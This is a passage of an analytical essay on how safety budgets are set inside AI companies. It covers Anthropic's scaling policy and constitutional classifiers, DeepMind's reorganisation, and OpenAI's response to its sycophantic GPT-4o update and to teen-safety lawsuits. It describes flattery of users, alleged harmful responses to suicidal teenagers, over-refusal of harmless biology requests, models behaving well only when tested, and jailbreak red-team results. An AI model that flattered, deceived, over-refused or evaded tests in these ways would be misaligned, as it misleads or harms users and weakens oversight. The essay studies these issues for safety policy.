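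The first objection doesn't apply to a promise like OpenAI's 20%, since a team with a share of compute can spend it on whatever research currently looks best. The second closely matches what happened to that promise. But Wiblin pointed out that people outside a company may have no reason to trust the judgement of those inside it, and they can at least campaign for a rule. Shah's answer is to have expert auditors with real access supervise AI companies, much as central banks supervise commercial banks. In the meantime, he would like more detailed scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which one person runs, apparently part-time. Auditors would need access that a company couldn't withdraw at will, so unless a law required that access, the company would have to make a binding commitment to provide it. Shah has some sympathy for promises of access, but worries that outside testers might leak information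 about weapons.

### What outsiders can see

There is little independent evidence about influence inside DeepMind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro for leaving out figures that readers needed. One cyber test had helped Google conclude that the model was below a danger threshold, but the report gave no scores for it. Shah replied that the test was sound enough for the decision but still changing, so publishing details would have caused confusion later. On biological and similar weapons, he conceded that it isn't easy to distinguish improving a test as models advance from moving the goalposts. He may be right on both points, but outsiders can't verify them.

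In August 2026, after the interviews, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Shah had cited the co-founder's mission as a sign that the company cares. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Hassabis remains chair and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over. Insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek report that draws on the Financial Times, describes the aim as turning London's research culture into a business built on products.

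Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on responsible AI would move from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Despite the headline, the report describes the group as a responsibility team and does not identify it as Shah's.

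This is all consistent with Shah's description of how a change gets into Gemini, but he was describing DeepMind when Hassabis still ran it. Its safety staff may now find out how much they depended on a sympathetic founder, as the Superalignment team did after losing Sutskever. If product leaders have gained power, a post like Dragan's matters more than it did, and a dedicated safety team has a greater need for someone in that post who shares its worries.

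## Anthropic: making safeguards a condition of release

Safety staff at Google DeepMind have to win over busy colleagues one change at a time. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out in advance which safeguards a model would need once it became dangerous enough, and the company promised not to release such a model without them. A rule like that makes catastrophic-risk work a requirement for launching a product, so nobody has to argue for it again at each budget meeting.

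This case also fits the strategy more closely than the earlier ones, because the most important safeguard came from a product-safety team whose leader, Mrinank Sharma, had joined Anthropic to contribute to AI safety.

### From a threshold to a budget

Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments, with stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) was the baseline, and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to make the released model hard to misuse and its weights hard to steal, since a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards.

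The policy also required Anthropic to apply the higher standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Safety staff could therefore get the safeguards paid for without proving that a model was dangerous. Inconclusive test results were enough, and tests for dangerous capabilities often produce them.

Suppose a finished model would earn $100 million a month, and a filter against bioweapons requests would cost $30 million to build. If the company can release the model without the filter, an executive will compare the filter with everything else $30 million could buy, and may well not fund it, since most victims of an attack wouldn't be customers. If a rule requires the filter before release, each month spent waiting for it costs the company $100 million, so product managers who want to launch have a reason to find engineers for the filter and put it in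 the release schedule. Anthropic hoped its policy would create this incentive, acting as "an internal forcing function". OpenAI's 20% pledge didn't create one, because no product launch depended on Superalignment getting its chips.

### The first activation

The threshold first mattered in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below it to be released under ASL-2 but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model, whether or not that model needed them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic couldn't say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and reserved the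 right to remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, but under ASL-2. The difference suggests the threshold affected spending. If fear of a scandal had been the main reason for the new safeguards, the company would have had some reason to put them on both models, though the weaker Sonnet 4 was also less likely to cause one.

Anthropic redirected several kinds of resources to safeguards. It built classifiers to screen conversations as they happened and slower monitors to check them afterwards. It paid rewards to outsiders who found weaknesses, hired firms to watch black markets for ways around its safeguards, and set up a process for exempting vetted users with legitimate work. To protect its model weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any employee's access.

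The clearest figure is the share of employees working on security, which Anthropic reported as 5.2%. The ASL-3 standard anticipated that 5–10% would be needed. Anthropic's figure is a much larger commitment than ten people in a company of thousands, but it is barely above the bottom of that range. It also includes "security-adjacent" roles, so Anthropic could have reached it partly by relabelling existing jobs. Anthropic gave no earlier figure for comparison. Any company with valuable trade secrets would pay for a good deal of security anyway, so the share added because of the standard is probably well below 5.2%.

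### Constitutional classifiers

The screening system is the best-documented part of ASL-3. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the method four months before Opus 4 came out. It starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content that might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of example requests and answers, and the researchers train classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

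The first research version of the classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an improved one covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers Anthropic first put on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. The company's main concern was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field, and the classifiers weren't meant to block every dangerous fact. Making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who extracts one fact gains much less than one who can keep getting answers.

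Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, says that in the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

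The researchers then built a version that needed less compute and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

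In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a system that guarded against questions on chemical weapons. It held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier than usual because participants learned from an automatic grader when they had succeeded, and the company didn't repair weaknesses during the week. Even so, the version that was cheap enough to use didn't match the prototype's perfect record.

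In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, with Sharma as the last-named author, presented a successor. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This worked better but used about 50% more compute. They then had a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger one. Finally, they added probes like those Google built for Gemini. The finished system used one-fortieth as much compute as the single large classifier.

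Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute on Opus 4 traffic. Increasing the original 23.7% by half and dividing by 40 gives just under 1%, which is consistent with that figure. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live conversations without blocking any, so the 0.05% estimates how often it would have refused users.

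Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design, and at that rate they would have found about four in the new one. If both systems were equally hard to break, and attempts were independent and equally skilled, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably at least as hard to break as the old one, but the cost savings are much more certain than any improvement in protection.

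### Why the cost matters when the safeguard is compulsory

A cheaper classifier matters even when a company's strict release rule requires it to pay for safeguards whatever they cost. Cost affects whether the company keeps the rule, whether it extends the safeguard to weaker models and other dangers, and whether competitors with no such rule copy the safeguard.

The table applies both versions' costs to the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and to a hypothetical ten million harmless requests. The dollar figures indicate only rough scale, since Anthropic doesn't guard every model this way and the $2.4 billion presumably already includes some classifiers.

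| | 2025 version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Cost on $2.4 billion of serving | about $570 million | about $24 million |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals per ten million harmless requests | 38,000 | 5,000 |

At the 2025 rate, half a year of screening would cost about twice what the whole AI safety field might cost in a year. A rule that can commit a company to spending that much is a powerful way to direct its budget. But the successor to that screening cut the cost by about 96% and probably protected people at least as well. Judged by the money it moved, the team would seem to have lost nearly all its budget. For a researcher on a product team, making a good safeguard cheap may be worth more than winning a bigger budget for an expensive one.

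The researchers changed their view of how practical the classifiers were. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the classifiers were still viable for deployment. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, many of them the same people, wrote that the first version's compute use and refusals had limited its viability.

Average refusal rates also don't show who gets refused. In one test, *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of harmless biological sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. It is unclear how much classifiers contributed to these refusals, because a model's own training can also make it refuse. But a rate of 0.05% across all traffic could include a much higher rate among biologists, who are valuable customers and perhaps the most likely to ask the company to relax its safeguards. Exemptions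 for vetted users partly address this problem.

Other developers have taken up similar methods. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how companies screen traffic, finds that compute and delay determine nearly every design choice, and that OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower ones examine. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a constitutional classifier whose weights anyone can download. If such copies prevent attacks, the Anthropic team deserves part of the credit, though Google's probes suggest that other companies were also working towards screening that uses little compute.

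### Version 3.0 and the dropped pledge

Anthropic's original policy promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

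The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' dangers and any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

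Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, in a post that doesn't mention the pause. First, its thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

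The first reason isn't a strong argument for dropping the promise to pause. Vague thresholds make it hard to persuade other companies and governments, as Anthropic says, but in May 2025 the company dealt with the same vagueness by applying the safeguards anyway. The third reason is more serious, because if nobody can build the required safeguards, the old policy would have stopped Anthropic while less careful companies continued. But the promise to pause would also have had its greatest effect in that situation.

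Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the change to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

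Critics had doubted the policy for some time. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the day Opus 4 came out. Another essay, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that pressure to raise money and keep up with competitors influences the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. In the weeks before version 3.0, Fortune reported that some people called Anthropic's approach "safety theater", meaning good branding with no promise to implement anything. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, denied this. Anthropic did build and pay for its ASL-3 safeguards, which contradicts the strongest form of that charge. The criticism is more convincing when applied to promises that would cost much more.

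### What a revisable threshold is worth

When a model reaches a threshold the company set for itself, the company can pay for the safeguard, hold back the model or weaken the rule, and it will tend to choose the cheapest option. Suppose that missing a launch would cost $500 million, and that weakening the rule would cost $100 million through resignations, lost customers and bad publicity. The company will then build a $50 million safeguard. If the safeguard costs $200 million, the company will weaken the rule, even though the safeguard costs far less than missing the launch. It will therefore spend at most $100 million, the cost of weakening the rule, to meet its threshold.

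Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It met ASL-3 at what it calls "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", then rewrote the policy before reaching levels that might have cost much more to meet. These are only two decisions, and the company would say that impossibility and coordination mattered more than cost.

Anthropic has also begun to revise its policy often. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3, and the company issued five versions, 3.0 to 3.4, between February and July 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after at least four revisions since February, so anyone judging that release against the chemical and biological thresholds first has to check which version applied. Frequent revision doesn't necessarily weaken a policy. Shah's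 argument that companies shouldn't bind themselves to ideas they may outgrow applies here too, and a rule written in 2023 would inevitably need correcting. But a safety team can't plan around a requirement that may change before its project is finished.

Staff can make it harder for Anthropic to weaken its safety policy. If many valuable employees would resign over a weaker rule, the company has to take that loss into account, so worried people on product teams may help keep the policy strong without ever proposing a safeguard. California, New York and the European Union have also begun requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks, which makes it harder to weaken one quietly, though a company can still openly publish a weaker policy. Anthropic still relies on its policy in public. When another researcher's resignation later brought criticism, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest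 safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company pointed to the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

### Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before version 3.0 took effect. In a public letter to colleagues, he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes his list of achievements, which includes an early AI safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which he helped deploy.

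Sharma also wrote in the letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

Sharma didn't say what those pressures were. The passages that newspapers quoted name no executive, launch, budget or broken rule. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for its vagueness, and South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) described it as a lament that accuses nobody. The Decoder took it to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. That is possible, but a person can feel such pressure in any company, and Sharma said he had felt it in himself too. Nothing he is quoted as saying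 connects his departure with the dropped pledge, though the two happened close together.

Anthropic hadn't answered Gizmodo when its article came out and didn't immediately respond to Fortune. The main response came from Ethan Perez, a safety leader at the company and a senior author of both classifier papers. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reports that he told The Telegraph that Sharma's work had been critical in helping Anthropic and other AI companies reach "a much higher level of safety than we otherwise would have". Perez directly claims that the work made a difference, but he was a close colleague praising someone who was leaving.

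### Whose plan was it?

The classifiers achieve much of what supporters of the strategy hope for. A researcher motivated by safety led the product-safety team that built them to help prevent a catastrophe, and the company deployed them in its products and kept improving them. But it is doubtful that he or his team redirected the budget.

People worried about AI catastrophe founded Anthropic, and its leaders adopted the scaling policy in September 2023, well before the Safeguards Research Team existed. Sharma and colleagues note in a footnote to their paper that they did the work as part of the company's commitments under that policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, is one of the paper's senior authors. The leaders had already decided to pay for such safeguards, and the staff worked out how to make them effective and affordable. The next candidate for Sharma's job might well have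 cared about the same things, since Anthropic attracts applicants like Joe Carlsmith who want to work on AI risk.

Jan Leike's career suggests the same thing. After he left OpenAI, where the Superalignment team had been short of compute, he became a senior author on both classifier papers at Anthropic, and the company put the system into production. The two projects are too different for a clean comparison, because it is much easier to persuade executives to back a filter that lets a model launch than research on superintelligence. Still, Leike seems to have had more success at a company whose leaders had tied safety work to a release.

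A safeguards researcher's contribution also depends on how firm the release rule is. If the rule had been completely firm, Anthropic would have held back Opus 4 until somebody built adequate protection. A good researcher would then have improved the protection, but would also have helped the company launch a more capable product sooner. If the company would have released the model anyway, perhaps by softening the standard, her work would have protected people from a model they were going to face regardless. Her effect on safety is therefore largest when the rule is weak, because under a strong rule much of the benefit comes from the leaders who wrote it.

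## Trust-and-safety budgets and the pull of everyday harms

Anthropic's leaders decided in 2023 which catastrophic risks their safeguards staff would have to prepare for. Trust and safety teams have a harder time planning that far ahead, because much of their work starts when a user, journalist or lawyer finds a new harm. They have the money, reviewers and abuse-detection tools that a researcher worried about catastrophic risk wants. But they have to respond within days to a report that a chatbot encouraged a suicide, while preparing for a possible pandemic has no such deadline. OpenAI's consumer safety work since April 2025 gives some idea of how a company sets priorities under that pressure.

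### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it fawn over users. The model praised poor ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an overly flattering model. Staff had combined several changes that each looked good separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had already discussed flattery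 as a risk, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch review had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because the standard test results were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

This case is awkward for anyone who hopes to promote safety as product quality. The imagined researcher got compute for deception tests because customers hated being misled. But in April 2025, the product measurements favoured the worse model, and the testers had only their intuition to counter them.

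Publicity changed the priority given to sycophancy within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users and concern among AI experts and former executives. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a change in its personality was bound to become news.

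In response, OpenAI required new flattery tests, more weight for hands-on testing and, for some releases, an extra trial with volunteers. It also made a change that matters for catastrophic risk, promising to treat deception, hallucination, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the measurements were imperfect and users liked the model. Until then, the tests that could stop a launch had mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI had also tested for deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches.

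That gives deception tests a place in the release process. Public embarrassment was the main reason for the promise, and OpenAI would surely have added flattery tests whoever worked there. It is less clear whether it would have added deception tests anyway, since the scandal was about flattery. Someone inside the company may have used the occasion to widen the fix, or the drafters may have listed similar problems together. The promise also leaves staff to judge how much deception is too much, so its value depends on who makes that judgement.

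### Lawsuits, teenagers and people in distress

The next pressure came from the courts. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that plaintiffs in several wrongful-death suits allege that ChatGPT coached teenagers to take their own lives or responded badly to their suicidal feelings. OpenAI has denied the allegations in one suit, over the death of Adam Raine at 16. A lawsuit can occupy a company for much longer than a week of bad press, and it may force managers to explain what they knew and what they did about it.

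In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with new rules for how its models should treat users under 18, along with guidance for teenagers and parents (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). Lawmakers, teachers and child-safety advocates were demanding proof that AI companies could protect young people (Knutsson, 2025, *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*). OpenAI's *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* says the company isn't waiting for regulation, but also offers the blueprint to policymakers as a starting point for setting standards. The prospect of regulation was therefore probably already affecting the company's budget.

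OpenAI also wants to keep its teenage users. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues that shutting teenagers out until they turn 18 would leave them unprepared, and that access must come with protections designed for them. Like Anthropic's classifiers, these protections help a company keep offering a product that would otherwise be hard to defend.

The work kept growing in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described training models to refuse help with violence and to notice subtle signs that someone might be planning it. On 18 August the company began releasing ChatGPT for Teens worldwide, with parental controls and stronger safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that age prediction and parental monitoring still have limits. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Announces 'ChatGPT for Teens' with Safety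 Protections* notes that the product builds on earlier efforts to alert parents when a conversation shows signs of distress. OpenAI followed with a community safety report and more protections for teenagers on 30 October.

OpenAI publishes no headcount for this work, but the features suggest what it involves. Age prediction needs a model that guesses a user's age, and a way to correct the error when it mistakes an adult for a child. Alerts need linked family accounts and a reliable way to recognise distress. Lawyers, clinicians and policy staff have to agree on the rules, and engineers have to keep the features working when the underlying model changes.

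The number of users makes these demands hard to postpone. If one in 10,000 of 500 million weekly users were in crisis, that would be 50,000 people a week. The same team might recognise only a handful of serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon in a year, or none. A manager who assigns staff by the number of reports would put almost everyone on helping users in crisis.

Deadlines add to the effect. Suppose a trust and safety lead has 20 people, four of whom work on biological misuse, and a lawsuit forces her to reassign ten of them for three months. If she takes half of every group, the biological work loses two people. If she starts with the projects that nobody outside will miss this quarter, it loses all four. Three such emergencies in a year, each taking all four, would leave the biological work unstaffed for nine months. But a lawsuit may also persuade executives to approve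 ten new posts, so that the biological work loses nobody and gets better tools. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened at OpenAI.

### French-Owen's account

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, worked at the company from May 2024 to June 2025 and published an account of his time there that July. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes him as seeing "more focus on practical risks" than on "theoretical ones". He counted hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, bioweapons, self-harm and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) as practical risks, and an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and power-seeking as theoretical ones. Çelebi (2025), in *A former engineer reveals what it's really like inside OpenAI*, adds that researchers at OpenAI do study long-term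 risks.

French-Owen's list of practical risks includes bioweapons, so OpenAI's safety staff were not focused only on everyday harms. His division is closer to one between misuse by people and misbehaviour by AI. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* divides risks in much the same way, putting phishing, scams and harm "at a new scale" under human misuse, and misaligned AI in a separate category. Trust-and-safety budgets may therefore expand fairly easily to cover catastrophic misuse, but hardly at all to cover loss of control.

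He was reporting an impression based on a limited view of the company. He worked on one product, and OpenAI restricted who could read many of its internal discussions. It also grew from about 1,000 people to over 3,000 while he was there, and he arrived in the month it closed its Superalignment team. But OpenAI's own account of its launch process, published a few weeks before he left, supports his impression. According to that account, tests for malicious use could block a release, models near the frontier were checked for cyberattack and bioweapon risks, and tests for deception mostly tracked progress. OpenAI had little reason to invent the detail about deception tests, since it reflects poorly on the company.

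The emphasis may have changed since. OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, listed nine items between 7 October and 9 November 2026. One covered the community safety report and teenagers, and another covered deceptive "false front" operations, but two others covered detecting misalignment in frontier models and a new way to track and stop AI workloads. The titles don't show how many people work on each topic, but OpenAI evidently now wants people to know it is working on risks that French-Owen would have called theoretical.

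His description of how projects start is more encouraging for the strategy. He wrote that individual researchers each acted like a "mini-executive" and that small groups began work without permission, with teams forming around whatever showed promise. This resembles the freedom that Shlegeris assumes his ten employees have. But urgent products benefit from the same freedom. According to Çelebi's summary, a team of about 17 built and launched Codex in seven weeks, and a company that can assemble a team that quickly can also pull people off less urgent projects at the same speed.

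### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Even if most of the budget goes to everyday harms, some of what it buys could also help against larger ones. Abuse detection is the best example. In answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it responds to patterns of abuse as they emerge, limits their impact on its platform, and uses what it learns to improve its models' defences. Stopping a fraud ring takes much the same work as stopping someone seeking help with a pathogen. In both cases, a classifier flags a conversation, a reviewer reads it, and an investigator looks for linked accounts and closes them.

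Companies can also reuse classifiers for purposes they didn't originally plan. OpenAI built some to detect hate speech, violence and self-harm, then used them to filter training data for its models. More recently, it released teen-safety policies for a general safety model and invited developers to adapt them. Because that model applies written policies, someone could also write one about pathogens for it.

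Screening for biological misuse still needs training examples and expertise that consumer safety work doesn't supply. Biological attacks produce very few real examples, compared with thousands from everyday abuse, so researchers have to invent them to train classifiers, as Anthropic did. Staff also need to know enough biology to tell a worrying question from a student's homework.

A classifier's mistakes also matter more against a determined attacker than in everyday moderation. A classifier that catches 95% of abusive messages greatly improves a consumer product. But if each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why closing accounts after the first few attempts could matter more than a slightly better classifier. The attacker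 could still open another account or go to a different company.

Tests for flattery are less useful for preventing loss of control than they seem. They check whether a model will tell people something unwelcome, which is part of honesty. Learning to overrule users' ratings is also valuable for a company, and the launch meeting that reviews flattery results can consider results on deception too. But flattery usually shows up in ordinary conversation, because the model isn't hiding it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every flattery test and still be dangerous. Age prediction and parental controls are even less useful for preventing loss of control.

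In April 2025, OpenAI fixed a problem with a new model by restoring the old one. It noticed the problem in about two days and could undo the change in one more, because the harm was visible and mostly reversible. The same remedy wouldn't work for an epidemic, because restoring an old model wouldn't undo the harm. OpenAI accepts part of this point, since it tests for known frontier risks before launch and relies on real-world use to reveal subtler problems.

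Critics doubt that developers can learn so much from experience with today's models. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that existing precautions can stop working when a new model is different enough, and that people who wait for visible harm will respond too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, disputes OpenAI's optimism about continuous progress. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* notes that OpenAI expects AI to change the world as much in a few years as the last five centuries have. MIRI finds this expectation reasonable, but thinks it relies on new processes, such as AI improving itself, rather than on current trends continuing. This disagreement matters much more for loss of control than for misuse, because next year's requests for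 help with a pathogen will probably look a lot like this year's.

### The case for spending on everyday harms

Many people would object to redirecting this money at all, because a teenager's death matters in itself, not just as a warning of a larger disaster. If a company's product contributed to the death, the company has a duty to that family that it doesn't have to hypothetical future victims. It also knows much more about how to prevent the next such death than about how to prevent an AI takeover. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* treats protecting young people as a minimum obligation for companies.

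Some people in the field worry about diversion in the opposite direction. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a concern that vague AI guidelines may direct attention to abstract future technologies instead of problems that are already pressing. On this view, researchers motivated by catastrophic risk are taking budget from work on present problems.

The objection is right about which money to move. Helping ChatGPT respond properly to a suicidal user does much more good per dollar than making image generation slightly faster. Someone on a trust and safety team who wants more catastrophic-risk work should therefore try to expand the team's budget at the expense of product features, or build tools that address both everyday and catastrophic harms, before reassigning anyone who works on users in distress. But the objection doesn't show that companies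 already spend enough on catastrophic risk, since a duty to current users is compatible with a duty not to help someone cause a pandemic.

### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

People have already tried to change technology companies from inside. In the years before ChatGPT, many large companies hired "responsible AI" staff to make their systems fairer, more transparent and more accountable. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed some of these staff for *Owning Ethics* (2019), as did Ali, Christin and colleagues for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Rakova and colleagues also interviewed some.

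| Study | Interviews | Participants | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Mostly team leaders or senior staff responsible for ethics, at companies with over 1,000 employees | Fieldwork and documents |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, from 19 organisations | Staff whose work affected AI products, 21 of them in the US | A workshop at a machine-learning conference |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former responsible-AI staff, some in trust and safety, plus four people in other machine-learning jobs | About 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars |

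Outside pressure dominates these accounts too. Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed cited it as a main reason their jobs existed. In interviews from late 2019, Rakova and colleagues found that companies most often acted after disastrous press coverage. Some staff raised the threat of such coverage in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out.

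The companies measured success by revenue, clicks, user numbers and launches, which didn't reflect the benefit of this work. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. Engineers who wanted to help asked what score their model had to reach, and often nobody could tell them. Catastrophic risk is even harder to measure, because success means that nothing happens. But safety frameworks now set thresholds for some dangers, so today's risk-motivated staff have an answer that the earlier group lacked.

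Some participants in the study by Ali and colleagues tried a small version of this strategy. Those without their own budgets asked product teams to pay for better data or fairness tests out of project budgets. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help make a better product. These requests worked best early in a product's design. Teams that liked the idea but were close to a launch said they had no time.

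Staff also tended to work closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. A director who had never consulted his company's fairness team told the interviewer that ethical problems rarely came up there, though academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. Staff therefore reached the willing teams first, and those teams may have needed the least persuading.

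All three studies found that staff depended on senior sponsors. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support delaying a launch over an ethical problem. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships staff had built, and the intern had three bosses in three months. Superalignment had the same problem on a larger scale after Sutskever lost his influence.

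This work placed a considerable personal burden on staff. Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did it in their own time, and one said many volunteers struggled to account for it in performance reviews. A trust and safety employee told Ali and colleagues that he left a previous company because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and had no protection. Many participants thought staff from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure than others.

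These studies are small, and their participants weren't randomly sampled. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviewees worked mainly on fairness, often at companies whose leaders had no special interest in it, whereas some leaders of frontier companies say openly that AI could be catastrophic. A risk-motivated engineer with rare skills can also find another job more easily than a volunteer from human resources could in 2019. None of the studies measured how much money anyone moved. The findings about outside pressure and product metrics apply best to frontier companies, because both were evident at OpenAI in 2025.

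Rakova and colleagues also report several more successful cases, in which a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed. These staff shifted headcount with evidence about a particular model, not a general argument about ethics. A researcher worried about biological misuse could do the same by showing that an unreleased model gives dangerous help. It would be much harder to show that a model might seek power in some future situation, because the model may not do anything wrong in testing.

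## What the 2026 security incidents did to budgets

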